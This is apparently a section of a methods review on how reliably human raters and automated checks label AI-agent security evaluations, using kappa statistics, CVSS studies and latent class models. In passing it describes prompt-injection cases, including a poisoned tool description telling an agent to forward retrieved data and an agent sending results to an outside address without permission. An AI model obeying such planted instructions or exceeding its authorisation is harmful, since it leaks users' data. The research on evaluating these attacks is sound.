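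| Question | Cases | Agreement | Kappa | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: verdict | 35 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.40 to 0.86 |
| First study: type of failure | 29 | 76% | 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| First study: verdict and type combined | 35 | 77% | 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| Second study: verdict | 60 | 88% | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| Second study: failure or false alarm | 60 | 90% | 0.74 | 0.55 to 0.94 |

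The intervals use the standard large-sample formula for Cohen's kappa. The first study calls its agreement "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but its interval extends from the bottom of "moderate" to "almost perfect".

The first study presents the combined kappa of 0.71 as its main result. It is the highest of the three, although the raters agreed on 27 of 35 cases, compared with 28 for the verdict alone. Kappa is higher because combining the two questions gives six possible answers instead of three, which lowers chance agreement from 0.45 to 0.20.

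The true intervals are probably wider, because many cases come from the same programming task. In the second study, the 95 confirmed failures came from only 19 tasks, and one task supplied 16 of them. Bai and colleagues compared their method's labels with one rater's labels for whether the agent had introduced the vulnerable code or found it already there. The labels differed on 15 cases, 7 of them from the task with 16 failures.

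### A wrong value, quietly replaced

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited programs that automatically label what an agent did. In most of their tests, an agent solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. An agent that noticed could run the calculation again or say that the result was wrong. Often it did neither and carried on with the right number. Adeniji and colleagues call this a quiet replacement.

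Two raters reviewed 60 of these faults without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on which value the agent carried forward in 32 of 35 events, or 91% (interval 78% to 97%). They agreed on whether it was a quiet replacement in only 24 of 42, or 57% (42% to 71%), with a kappa of 0.17.

The written definition of a quiet replacement excludes events in which the agent repeated the same calculation, but one rater seems to have applied it differently. Eight of the 18 disagreements were over such events, which one rater labelled quiet replacements and the other did not. Without those eight events, agreement would be 24 of 34, or 71%. A few practice events might have revealed the misunderstanding.

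Raters could call an event unclear, so the two percentages leave out different events. If every omitted event counts as a disagreement, agreement is 53% on the value and 40% on quiet replacement, and the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 13.

The raters also labelled 40 whole traces. They agreed on all 40 about whether the final answer was right (kappa 1), but on only 30 about whether the agent had really verified its work (kappa 0.29). None of these tests involved an attacker, but security raters face a similar question when an agent does not follow a planted instruction, because it may have recognised the attack or just missed the text.

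### Are outcomes easier to agree on than causes?

The table brings together the main figures. They are kappas unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Raters | Items with more than one rater | Question | Agreement | Published interval | Before adjudication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 graduate students | 50 unsafe traces | Risk source; failure mode; harm | 85%; 67%; 85% match with final label | None | Yes |
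| Ma and colleagues | 6 experts, at least 3 per task | 435 tasks; number of steps not given | Plausible task; harmful step | 0.75; 0.82 | None | Not stated |
| Ying and colleagues | 2 raters | 126 cases | Outcome; layer of defence | 0.79; 0.74 | None | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 2 product-operations professionals | 158 representative and 40 borderline actions | Safe, unsafe or no use | 0.78; 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.87; 0.57 to 0.91 | Yes |
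| Truong-Le and colleagues | 2 raters | 159 attacks; 154 safeguards | Attack class; safeguard target | 0.75; 0.37 | None | Yes |
| Mehta and Deshkumar | 2 researchers | 303 job adverts | Relevant to security; type of abuse | 0.86; 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.93; 0.73 to 0.89 | Yes, but counts conflict |
| Bai and colleagues, first study | 2 of the authors | 35 and 29 repairs | Verdict; type of failure | 0.63; 0.66 | None | Yes |
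| Bai and colleagues, second study | 2 raters, one of whom helped design the method | 60 repairs for each question | Verdict; origin of the code; exact edit | 0.73; 0.78; 0.58 | None | Yes |
| Adeniji and colleagues | 2 raters | 42 events; 40 traces | Quiet replacement; verification | 0.17; 0.29 | None | Yes |
| *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* | 3 raters | Web payloads, number not given | Total score | 0.22 to 0.41 by pair | None | Yes; 0.93 to 0.97 after calibration |

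Comparisons within studies give mixed results on whether raters agree more about what happened than about why. These comparisons at least hold the raters constant, whereas comparisons between studies cannot test the question because the raters, items and rules all differ.

Adeniji and colleagues' raters agreed far more on the value the agent used than on how it came to use it, which fits the pattern. But Li and colleagues' students matched the key as often on the source of the risk, which is a cause, as on the harm. In the first repair study, kappa was slightly higher for the type of failure than for the verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues defined their attack classes by causal mechanism, and those classes had the highest kappa in their study.

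The second repair study suggests another explanation, which is that raters agree less when a question requires more detail. On the same 60 confirmed failures, the raters agreed 54 times on whether the agent had introduced the vulnerable code, but only 45 times on the exact edit that introduced it. Both questions are about causes, but the second requires a more specific answer. Raters who disagree on the first will normally disagree on the second too, because one names an edit and the other says there was none.

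The easier questions each seem to have a written rule that the rater can apply to something visible in the trace, such as whether the agent used the number 30 or whether the vulnerable line was in the original file. By contrast, deciding whether an agent "really verified" a result means guessing at its reasons, and choosing one of 14 failure modes means ranking several that may all apply. This explanation came after the results, so it needs a test on new data.

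Some of the differences may come from how the items were selected. Li and colleagues' students saw only unsafe traces, so they never had to decide whether an attack had succeeded. Truong-Le and colleagues' raters classified only the attacks that both had found, which were perhaps the clearest ones.

Three studies label severity or how well intent is concealed, but none reports how well raters agreed on these labels. Tang and colleagues sort their 700 phone moments into four levels of severity, the first repair study rates each failure from low to critical, and OASIS grades how well each request conceals its intent. A team with three engineers could fill this gap by having them label success, route and severity on the same traces and publishing the counts for each question.

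### Who did the rating, and what went unreported

Researchers choose which agreement figures to publish, and this problem extends beyond the missing severity figures. The first repair study classifies failures along four dimensions but reports agreement only for the verdict and one of those dimensions. Li and colleagues had two people review each of 1,000 traces, which would be the largest set of double reviews of agent traces in the table, but published only the number of corrections. The web-payload study is more open and states that it did not collect independent agreement for two of its label types.

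Some low agreement figures may go unpublished. A team that finds a kappa of 0.3 in a pilot has good reason to rewrite its guidelines and try again, and it may publish only the second result. The new guidelines may well be better, but a reader who collects published kappas will then overestimate how well a new panel would agree on its first attempt.

Authors often act as raters. They know what each category is meant to cover, including details the guidelines omit, so outsiders may agree less. The second repair study allows a small test of this because one rater had helped design the method and the other had not. The method's edit matched the first rater's in 51 of 60 cases and the second rater's in 47. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

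Students may also label differently from working engineers. Li and colleagues' students know the research literature and may apply a taxonomy more carefully than someone who handles incidents for a living, but they may know less about which leaked file would get a company into trouble. None of these studies gave the same traces to students and professionals, so the direction of any difference is unknown. Ma and colleagues' six experts have the clearest security credentials in the table, but they worked from suggested labels.

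## Rating studies with security specialists and other experts

The researchers who built the agent-security datasets measured agreement as a side task. A few other studies were designed to examine how specialists rate the same cases. These studies used more raters, repeated the ratings or included interviews about the raters' reasons. Several concern severity, for which the agent studies reported no agreement figures.

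### Scoring software flaws

Security teams commonly grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which places the flaw in a severity band (low, medium, high or critical). Different analysts are supposed to give the same flaw the same score.

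*An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Holm and Afridi, 2015) reports an early test in which 384 people scored flaws under version 2 of the system. Each participant received the same three flaws and seven random ones from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the severity differed from the NVD's in 38% of the ratings. Like the graduate students' match with an answer key, that figure does not measure agreement between participants. The random flaws could not have shown much about that agreement, because the study covered more than 2,100 flaws and most had only one or two raters.

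Wunder and colleagues instead concentrated on eight flaws. They surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each person scored four of the flaws, so each flaw had 97 or 99 raters. They focused their analysis on three questions that experienced users had called contentious. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of raters who gave each answer. If 70% give one answer and 30% the other, two random raters agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

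| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attack come over the network or locally? | Malicious download, Google Chrome | Network, 70% | 58% |
| The same | Malicious PDF, Adobe Acrobat | Local, 60% | 52% |
| Does a victim have to do something? | Malicious script in a link | Yes, 76% | 64% |
| The same | Malicious script stored on a web page | Yes, 58% | 51% |
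| Does the damage reach beyond the flawed component? | Each of five flaws | No, about 60% | 52% |

Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. The researchers chose these questions because they are harder than most, but the flaws were of common types that most participants often rated at work.

Participants' years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how many of their answers matched the official guidance. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them.

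Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again.

| Flaw | Repeat ratings | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script stored on a web page | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Web server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Malicious PDF, Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for browser cookies | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

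In 43% of the repeat ratings, participants gave a different severity than they had the first time. 68% of participants changed at least one of the two ratings they repeated, which is the share we would expect if everyone were equally likely to change a rating, so the inconsistency was probably not confined to a few careless people. Ratings went up about as often as down, so the group's overall severity could stay almost the same while individual ratings changed a lot.

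The 43% probably overstates how often people change their minds about ordinary flaws. Wunder and colleagues selected the stored script and the PDF because participants had scored them less consistently than similar flaws. The other two items are weaknesses that make an attack easier but do not allow one by themselves, and several participants thought CVSS should not score them. Even so, the result makes a panel's kappa harder to interpret, because if one person's labels change this much over time, three people can disagree often without holding different views.

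### What severity bands hide

Agreement on severity was much higher in a study of AI agents that make purchases. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting such agents pay on a user's behalf. They described 48 threats to it, and one rater scored them all. To check whether other experts would assign the same severity bands, they recruited eight people from universities and industry to rate 25 of the threats. All eight rated the same five threats, and four of them rated each of the other 20, which gave 120 sets of ratings.

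For each threat, the experts made 21 judgements: 11 for the newer CVSS version 4.0 and 10 on whether features of AI agents, such as memory or tool use, make the threat worse. The researchers calculated a score from these answers and looked up the band, so the experts did not choose a band themselves.

The study's target was for the lower end of the 95% interval for AC2 to reach at least 0.61.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
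|---|---|---|
| AC2, with partial credit for near misses | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with the same credit | 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 92% | 85% to 98% |

The study met its target, but the target was far too easy. Suppose raters ignored the threats and randomly labelled 75% of them medium and 25% high, a mix that roughly fits the published alpha and exact agreement. Two such raters would differ 37.5% of the time, always by one band. On a five-band scale from "none" to "critical", AC2 with squared weights counts a one-band difference as 0.94 of a full match. AC2 for these random labels would be 0.96, or 0.85 on a three-band scale, while alpha would be about 0.

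Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that 0.61, which comes from the Landis and Koch scale for kappa, is not a validated cut-off for this form of AC2. Alpha would have missed the same target. The rate of exact agreement is better evidence, because the experts agreed exactly on 92% of threats, while the random raters would have done so on only 62.5%. The experts also matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. All three intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of threats, but not from the choice of experts.

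Even perfect agreement on bands can hide large disagreements about the answers behind them. The study uses this formula:

score = 0.97 × (CVSS score + agent factors) / 2

Each of the ten agent factors counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. One threat, the reuse of an old payment authorisation, has a CVSS score of 8.9. If one expert marked all ten factors as absent and another marked five as fully present, their scores for the threat would be 4.3 and 6.7. Both scores are in the medium band (4.0 to 6.9), so the two experts would count as agreeing exactly.

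Near a boundary, by contrast, a small change in one factor can change the band. Another threat has a CVSS score of 8.3 and agent factors totalling 6.5, which gives a combined score of 7.2, or "high". Lowering one factor by half a point gives 6.9, or "medium". Aviv and colleagues report how well raters agreed on the bands but not how well they agreed on the 21 judgements, so readers cannot tell how often either situation arose.

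*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, the web-attack study described earlier, provides an example of such hidden disagreement. In one part of it, two experts scored 192 language-model explanations of attacks. Accuracy counted for half of the total, completeness for 30% and attention to context for 20%. The experts gave the same completeness score only 52% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24, even though the ICC for the total looked respectable at 0.76.

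Raters can also choose answers to get the score they want. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues thought a weakness deserved a low score and arbitrarily answered that the attacker needed physical access to get that result. Panels that calculate severity from several answers should therefore publish agreement on each answer as well as on the final severity band.

### Calibration and a fourth expert

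Practice and discussion can raise agreement greatly, but the final figure may show little about how well people would agree independently. In the web-attack study, the kappas between pairs of the three main raters went through three stages:

| Stage | Kappa for the total score, by pair |
|---|---|
| First round, without seeing one another's scores | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Relabelling with a more precise scoring guide | 0.53 to 0.65 |
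| After feedback and discussion | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The better guide probably contributed to the first increase, although the raters were also seeing the same attacks for a second time. The second increase came from adjudication, which raises kappa whether the raters agree on a correct score or a wrong one. The three final scores for an attack are effectively one joint score, and the study presents the last figures only as a sign of convergence.

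The middle row is therefore the best available estimate of how well these three people could apply the guide independently. The raters did not need calibration for severity, where their kappas were already between 0.71 and 0.80 in the first round. The example scenarios given for each of the five severity levels may have helped.

A fourth expert, who took no part in the discussion, then rated 200 attacks. These ratings can test whether the settled scores make sense to an outsider. The ICC with the settled total scores was 0.85, the average difference was 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and kappa for severity was 0.82.

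Agreeing with a panel's joint score is easier than agreeing with one of its members, because some individual errors have cancelled out. If S is the reliability of a single rater and the panel's score behaves like an average of three independent ratings, the expected correlation between a new rater and the panel is:

correlation = √(S × reliability of the average)

By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a single-rater reliability of about 0.79. This is well above the middle stage's 0.53 to 0.65, so the final scores seem to reflect more than a compromise specific to the original experts. The check depends on the new expert rating before seeing the settled scores, because those scores could influence the ratings, just as suggested labels may have influenced the OASIS figures and made them hard to interpret.

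Adding one expert is also a weak check on the panel's scoring rules. If 40% of qualified people would reject the rules, a randomly chosen fourth expert would still accept them 60% of the time. Agreement was lower on disguised attacks, such as those with encoded text, than on the originals (ICC 0.73 versus 0.87), so a security team should show its outside rater some of the disguised instructions that agents encounter.

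### Three psychiatrists who could not agree

Calibration does not always work. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 language model responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including potential harm, empathy and whether the model was clear about its limitations. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

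The pooled single-rater ICC was 0.27, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.29. Across individual criteria, the ICC ranged from 0.09 for clarity about limitations to 0.30. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled ICC to 0.53. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

Much of the disagreement was in a consistent direction. The most lenient psychiatrist, A, gave a higher score than the strictest, C, in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. On clarity about limitations, C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. In interviews, C reported giving high scores only to responses with an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied with responses that suggested professional help and contained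 no claim to offer therapy.

Three people were enough to expose this problem, although three people who agreed would have proved much less. The chi-squared limits for three raters show why. Applied roughly to an ICC of 0.27, they give these intervals for psychiatrists in general:

| Rater variance divided by residual variance | Interval for the ICC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
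| 2 | 0.01 to 0.42 |

Even the highest upper limit is far too low to count as reliable agreement. The intervals assume a random sample of psychiatrists, but Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose people with different specialities and approaches, which may have lowered agreement. Still, a labelling scheme that outsiders will use has to work for qualified people with different backgrounds, and this one failed for three such psychiatrists after training. A security team can run the same kind of test cheaply before it pays for a large dataset.

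The figure of 0.27 does not apply to security. An engineer can check a mail server's log to see whether an agent sent an invoice, whereas one of the psychiatrists remarked that there is no blood test for a good response. Severity ratings are more comparable to the psychiatrists' ratings. The psychiatrists had to imagine who would read each response, and they may have imagined different people. Engineers who grade the severity of a leaked file without knowing what it contained or whose it was similarly have to fill in the missing facts.

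### Error or judgement

Experts may disagree because some of them are wrong or because they hold different but defensible standards. Training should help if some are wrong, but if their standards differ, it can only make some of them give up their view. The evidence supports the first explanation for some questions and the second for others.

Some answers in the CVSS survey were clearly wrong under the system's own rules. For both malicious scripts, the official answer is that the damage reaches beyond the flawed component, but about 60% of participants answered that it does not. The majority of a random panel of three from this group would be wrong 65% of the time. Larger panels would be wrong more often, and the majority of all 97 raters was wrong. Having raters read the official guide would help, but adding more who had not read it would make the wrong answer look better supported.

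Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists' disagreements were different because each psychiatrist described a coherent approach: A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context. They argue that ratings made after further discussion would measure conformity within the group rather than independent professional judgement.

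The interviews and the lopsided scores support this explanation for the criterion on limitations. It is less certain for the remaining disagreement, because no one rated the same response twice. Some apparent differences in philosophy could be the kind of inconsistency that Wunder and colleagues found when people scored the same flaw again. The argument that C's scores were coherent also relies on C having given the highest scores for harm, but the paper describes 5 as the best score on that scale in one place and says higher scores mean more harm in another.

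Security specialists can have good reasons to disagree too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, asked organisations that publish CVSS scores why they sometimes score the same flaw differently. Some ship software with extra protection switched on by default, which makes certain flaws harder to exploit, so both scores can be right for the systems they describe. Analysts at the NVD also said they may have to assume the worst when a description leaves out important details. Telling raters which system to assume would remove both differences, whereas more training would not.

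A written rule can give a matter of judgement a correct answer. For example, when a malicious script sits on a web page, analysts can reasonably disagree about whether visiting the page counts as an action by the victim. Under the official CVSS examples, it does, so an analyst who answers "no action needed" may have a sensible opinion but is not following the standard. Jafari and colleagues are right that agreement reached this way measures conformity. Conformity to a published rule is often what users of a security dataset need, provided that they can read the rule and decide whether it suits them.

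A panel can test why its members disagree by relabelling some traces. Suppose the three engineers wait a few months and then relabel the ten traces on which they split, mixed with ten on which they agreed, which takes each of them five hours. If the lone dissenters had made random mistakes, at a rate of about 5%, they would probably repeat their dissent on at most one of the ten splits. If they were applying a different rule, they would repeat it on nearly all ten. If they repeated it on about half, the traces were probably too ambiguous for the engineers to label consistently. The ten splits come from only one set of 100 traces, but they should be enough to distinguish these extremes.

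How far a majority label can be trusted depends on why the engineers make mistakes or disagree. If each engineer is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and a two-to-one split is little cause for concern. If all three have misunderstood the same rule, the majority repeats the mistake. If they hold different standards, the majority label only reflects the standard that two of them shared. Averaging can likewise produce a score that no rater considers right. Psychiatrist A gave a response 4 for clarity about limitations and psychiatrist C gave it 2, but neither thought it deserved the average of 3. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a policy choice and recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, then keeping their ratings separate.

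Asking raters about separate facts can often remove a disagreement without hiding anyone's view. The psychiatrists could have recorded separately whether a response stated that it came from an AI and whether it suggested professional help. A and C would probably have agreed on both facts but still disagreed about which of them a good response needs. For the email attack, engineers could record whether the invoice left the company and whether the agent deleted the message. Users could then calculate their own success rates from the same labels, whether they count any leak as a success or require the agent to carry out the whole instruction.

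## Whether agreed labels are correct

A majority vote corrects independent mistakes but not shared ones. Suppose each of three engineers is right on 90% of traces and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of traces, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. The majority is therefore right on 97.2%.

Now suppose all three engineers share a blind spot. For example, perhaps none of them knows that data can leave a company through a calendar invitation, so they all mislabel the 5% of traces in which it does. If each engineer is still right on 90% of all traces, each has an independent error rate of 0.05/0.95 = 5.3% on the rest. The majority is then wrong on every blind-spot trace and on 0.8% of the others, for a total error rate of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.8%.

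| Panel of three | Each engineer's accuracy | Observed agreement | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90% | 0.82 | 2.8% |
| Blind spot on 5% of traces | 90% | 0.91 | 5.8% |
| Independent errors | 95% | 0.91 | 0.7% |

The blind spot doubles the majority's error rate but also raises agreement, because the engineers agree on every trace that they all get wrong. Judged by agreement alone, the panel looks like one with more accurate engineers, whose majority is wrong only an eighth as often. Other agreement coefficients would not help, because they are all calculated from the labels alone, and three engineers who wrongly answer no to a successful attack produce the same labels as three who correctly answer no to a failed one.

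Adding more raters with the same blind spot doesn't help either. The majority label from five of them would be wrong 5.1% of the time, and adding more would never bring that below 5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the most common one among 100 people. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The design effect, applied to raters instead of traces, turns this into a number of independent votes:

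effective votes = R / [1 + (R − 1) × error correlation]

For the nine models, this gives 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of those errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences.

The errors of the three engineers with the blind spot have a correlation of 0.47, so their three votes are worth about 1.5 independent votes. In Kohli's study, human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models' errors, but the annotators were not colleagues with the same training. Calibrating by discussion can also spread one engineer's blind spot to the others.

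### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A latent class model can estimate how often raters are wrong when nobody knows the right answers. It treats the truth as a hidden class and finds the error rates that best explain the labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed this method for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) notes that for yes/no labels, their model reduces to the one Hui and Walter published in 1980.

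Each rater has two unknown error rates, a false-alarm rate f (answering yes to a failed attack) and a miss rate m (answering no to a successful one). The prevalence θ is also unknown. If errors are independent once the truth is given, the probability that three raters all answer yes is:

P(yes, yes, yes) = θ(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃) + (1 − θ)f₁f₂f₃

The other seven combinations of labels have similar formulas. The calculation starts from a provisional answer key, such as the majority labels, and estimates each rater's error rates against it. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each trace is a successful attack, then updates the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

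Whether the method can work at all depends on how many unknowns there are. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare them with the number of free counts, meaning the counts that can vary once the total number of items is fixed:

| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns (2R + 1) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Free counts (2ᴿ − 1) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

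Three raters provide just enough data to estimate how often each one is wrong without knowing the correct labels, provided their errors are independent. The model fits equally well if the meanings of yes and no are swapped, so the analyst also has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

Of the three engineers' 100 traces, 6 had three yes labels, 5 had two, 5 had one and 84 had none. If we assume, to keep the arithmetic short, that all three engineers have the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate, these counts give a prevalence of 12.4%, a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a miss rate of 22%. A trace with two yes labels is then almost certainly a successful attack, and a trace with a single yes label has a 27% chance of being one. The majority labels would be wrong on about 1.5% of traces.

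All of this relies on independent errors. Suppose that five of the 84 traces with no yes labels were in fact successful attacks that fooled everyone:

| | Independent errors | Five more attacks that fooled everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks among 100 traces | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| Each engineer's miss rate | 22% | 44% |
| Majority error | 1.5% | 6.5% |

The 300 labels are the same in both columns, so the method gives the first column either way. With three raters, the labels also can't be used to test the assumption, because estimating the unknowns uses all the free counts. Walter and Irwig point out that positively correlated errors, which they consider the likely kind, make raters look more accurate than they are.

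The estimates are also imprecise. Walter and Irwig applied the method to three readers who examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. The readers missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of cases, but the standard error for the first reader was 11 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 2% to 45%. The second reader looked worst, but Walter and Irwig warn that a rater can look less skilled only because the other two make the same errors. They note that these results are consistent with correlated errors by the first and third readers.

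### Two raters, or four

Two engineers labelling one set of traces produce only three free counts, which are too few to estimate five unknowns: the prevalence of attacks and two error rates for each engineer. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that the error rates of two tests can be estimated by using both tests in two populations. If prevalence differs between the populations but the error rates do not, there are six unknowns and six free counts.

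The method was tried on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% and 3.1%, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with proven tuberculosis. Two engineers could similarly label traces from an undefended agent and a defended one. However, attacks that get past a defence may be better disguised, in which case the engineers would miss more of them and their error rates would differ between the two sets.

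With a fourth engineer, the data have six more free counts than the model has parameters, so it is possible to test whether independent errors fit the data. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may have low power and that a poor fit can have other causes. The test would also completely miss a blind spot if the engineers label the attacks that fool them exactly as they label failed attacks.

Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters have never met. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives the example of a disease that every test detects more easily in severe cases. Attacks also vary in how easy they are to detect. Every engineer will notice a leaked password file, but many will overlook a changed calendar entry.

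Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to the model, but each term is another unknown. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that the data then no longer contain enough information for a unique estimate. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with up to ten tests it is usually very hard to tell different forms of dependence apart, although the choice between them substantially changes the estimates.

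*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows, for labels from language models, that without any assumption about dependence between raters' errors, the true share can only be narrowed to a range. For example, the three engineers' majority labels call 11% of traces successful attacks. If outside evidence showed that the majority catches at least 60% of successful attacks and has a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, the true share would be between (0.11 − 0.02)/0.98 = 9% and 0.11/0.60 = 18%. The labels alone cannot establish the 60% and 2% limits.

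### Two unanimous reviewers and a codebook

Outside evidence on agent attacks often comes from an execution check, a program that tests what an attack did to the system. In the email example, it could search the mail server's log for the invoice. *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents in real operating systems, compared two automated methods with human labels for 351 cases. Kappa was 0.960 for labels based on snapshots of the system and 0.918 for labels based on the dialogue. The snapshot labels agreed better with the human labels, as expected, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

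Execution checks rely on rules that can be wrong. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier experiment with the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents discover and call tools. An agent reads a description of each tool, and in some runs the description contained an instruction to forward whatever the agent retrieved. The original grading program counted a run as a successful attack only if this instruction was present. An agent that made only the two tool calls the user had authorised could therefore be graded as compromised if the description contained the instruction and as harmless if it didn't.

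The experiment's 10,200 runs were exact repeats of 180 distinct requests, so the error was perfectly reproducible. Ahmed and Abbas wrote a new codebook that ignores whether the description was poisoned, and a program to apply it. Of 70 requests that the old program had labelled successful attacks or hijack attempts, 58 turned out to be authorised work.

Two reviewers then classified the 96 requests that the new program considered interpretable. They worked independently and did not know which descriptions were poisoned or what the program had decided. They agreed on all 96, for a kappa of 1, yet differed from the codebook on four:

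| Codebook's label | Requests | Both reviewers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised task completed | 89 | Same |
| Protected data sent out | 3 | Same |
| Task failed, no attack | 3 | Invalid record |
| Hijack attempt | 1 | Successful attack |

Kappa between the reviewers' labels and the codebook's is about 0.70, because most of the matches are on routine work. Outside the 89 completed tasks, the labels match on only three of seven requests.

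In the disputed hijack, the agent looked up the weather for the user and then sent the result to an outside address without permission. Under the codebook, an attack succeeds only if it completes an objective defined in advance. The reviewers considered the objective complete. Both sides accept that the agent sent the message and that the protected note never left the system. Checking the logs cannot resolve the dispute because they disagree about what "success" means.

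A program can apply a codebook consistently even if the codebook is wrong. This codebook was written after the experiment, and the old program was just as consistent. The reviewers' unanimity doesn't make them right either, since two people can misread a definition in the same way. For the three invalid records, the dispute is over whether a badly formed tool call counts as a failed task or as no usable evidence.

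Ahmed and Abbas kept the codebook's labels for their main results but published all four differences, so readers can see that the number of "successful attacks" is zero or one depending on the definition. They did not claim that either side's labels were the only valid ones. A larger gap in the review is that the reviewers never saw the 84 requests that the program had rejected as invalid.

### Vulnerability labels and executable tests

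*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared human labels with the results of running the code on a larger scale, using software vulnerabilities. Popular datasets label a function vulnerable if a security patch changed it, although patches often change harmless code too. Zhang and Chen used an AI agent to test 35,849 functions labelled this way. For each function, the agent rebuilt the unpatched software, searched for an input that would trigger a defect, and ran the same input on the patched version. This took about 20 minutes per function, and the audit cost $60,000, or less than $2 per function.

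The tests confirmed 57% of the labels and rejected 19%. Most of the rest remained undecided even though the agent had run an attack.

Two research teams, led by Risse and by Croft, had earlier checked some of the same functions by hand. The table compares their labels with the test results where both were conclusive. The intervals are approximate and come from a simple large-sample formula.

| Comparison | Functions | Agreement | Kappa | Approximate interval |
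|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risse's team and Croft's team | 70 | 77% | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Tests and Risse's team | 92 | 77% | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Tests and Croft's team | 63 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.13 to 0.59 |
| Tests and Risse's team, second dataset | 87 | 78% | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.70 |

On the first dataset, the tests agreed with Risse's team about as well as the two teams agreed with each other. The tests agreed less well with Croft's team, but this could be due to chance.

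The two expert teams, which had not been asked to work together, gave the same verdict on 54 functions. The tests contradicted ten of these shared verdicts, or nearly one in five. In nine cases, both teams had rejected the vulnerable label, but the agent triggered a defect. In the tenth, both teams had called the function vulnerable, but the tests indicated that it was not.

The teams were not necessarily wrong on all ten. Zhang and Chen count a label as confirmed if the function has any security defect that a test can trigger. Risse's team sometimes rejected a label because the reported vulnerability was in another function, or because the patch was not a security fix. These two reasons account for 17 of its 21 disagreements with the tests on the first dataset. A function can contain a real defect unrelated to the published report, so both verdicts may be correct under their own definitions.

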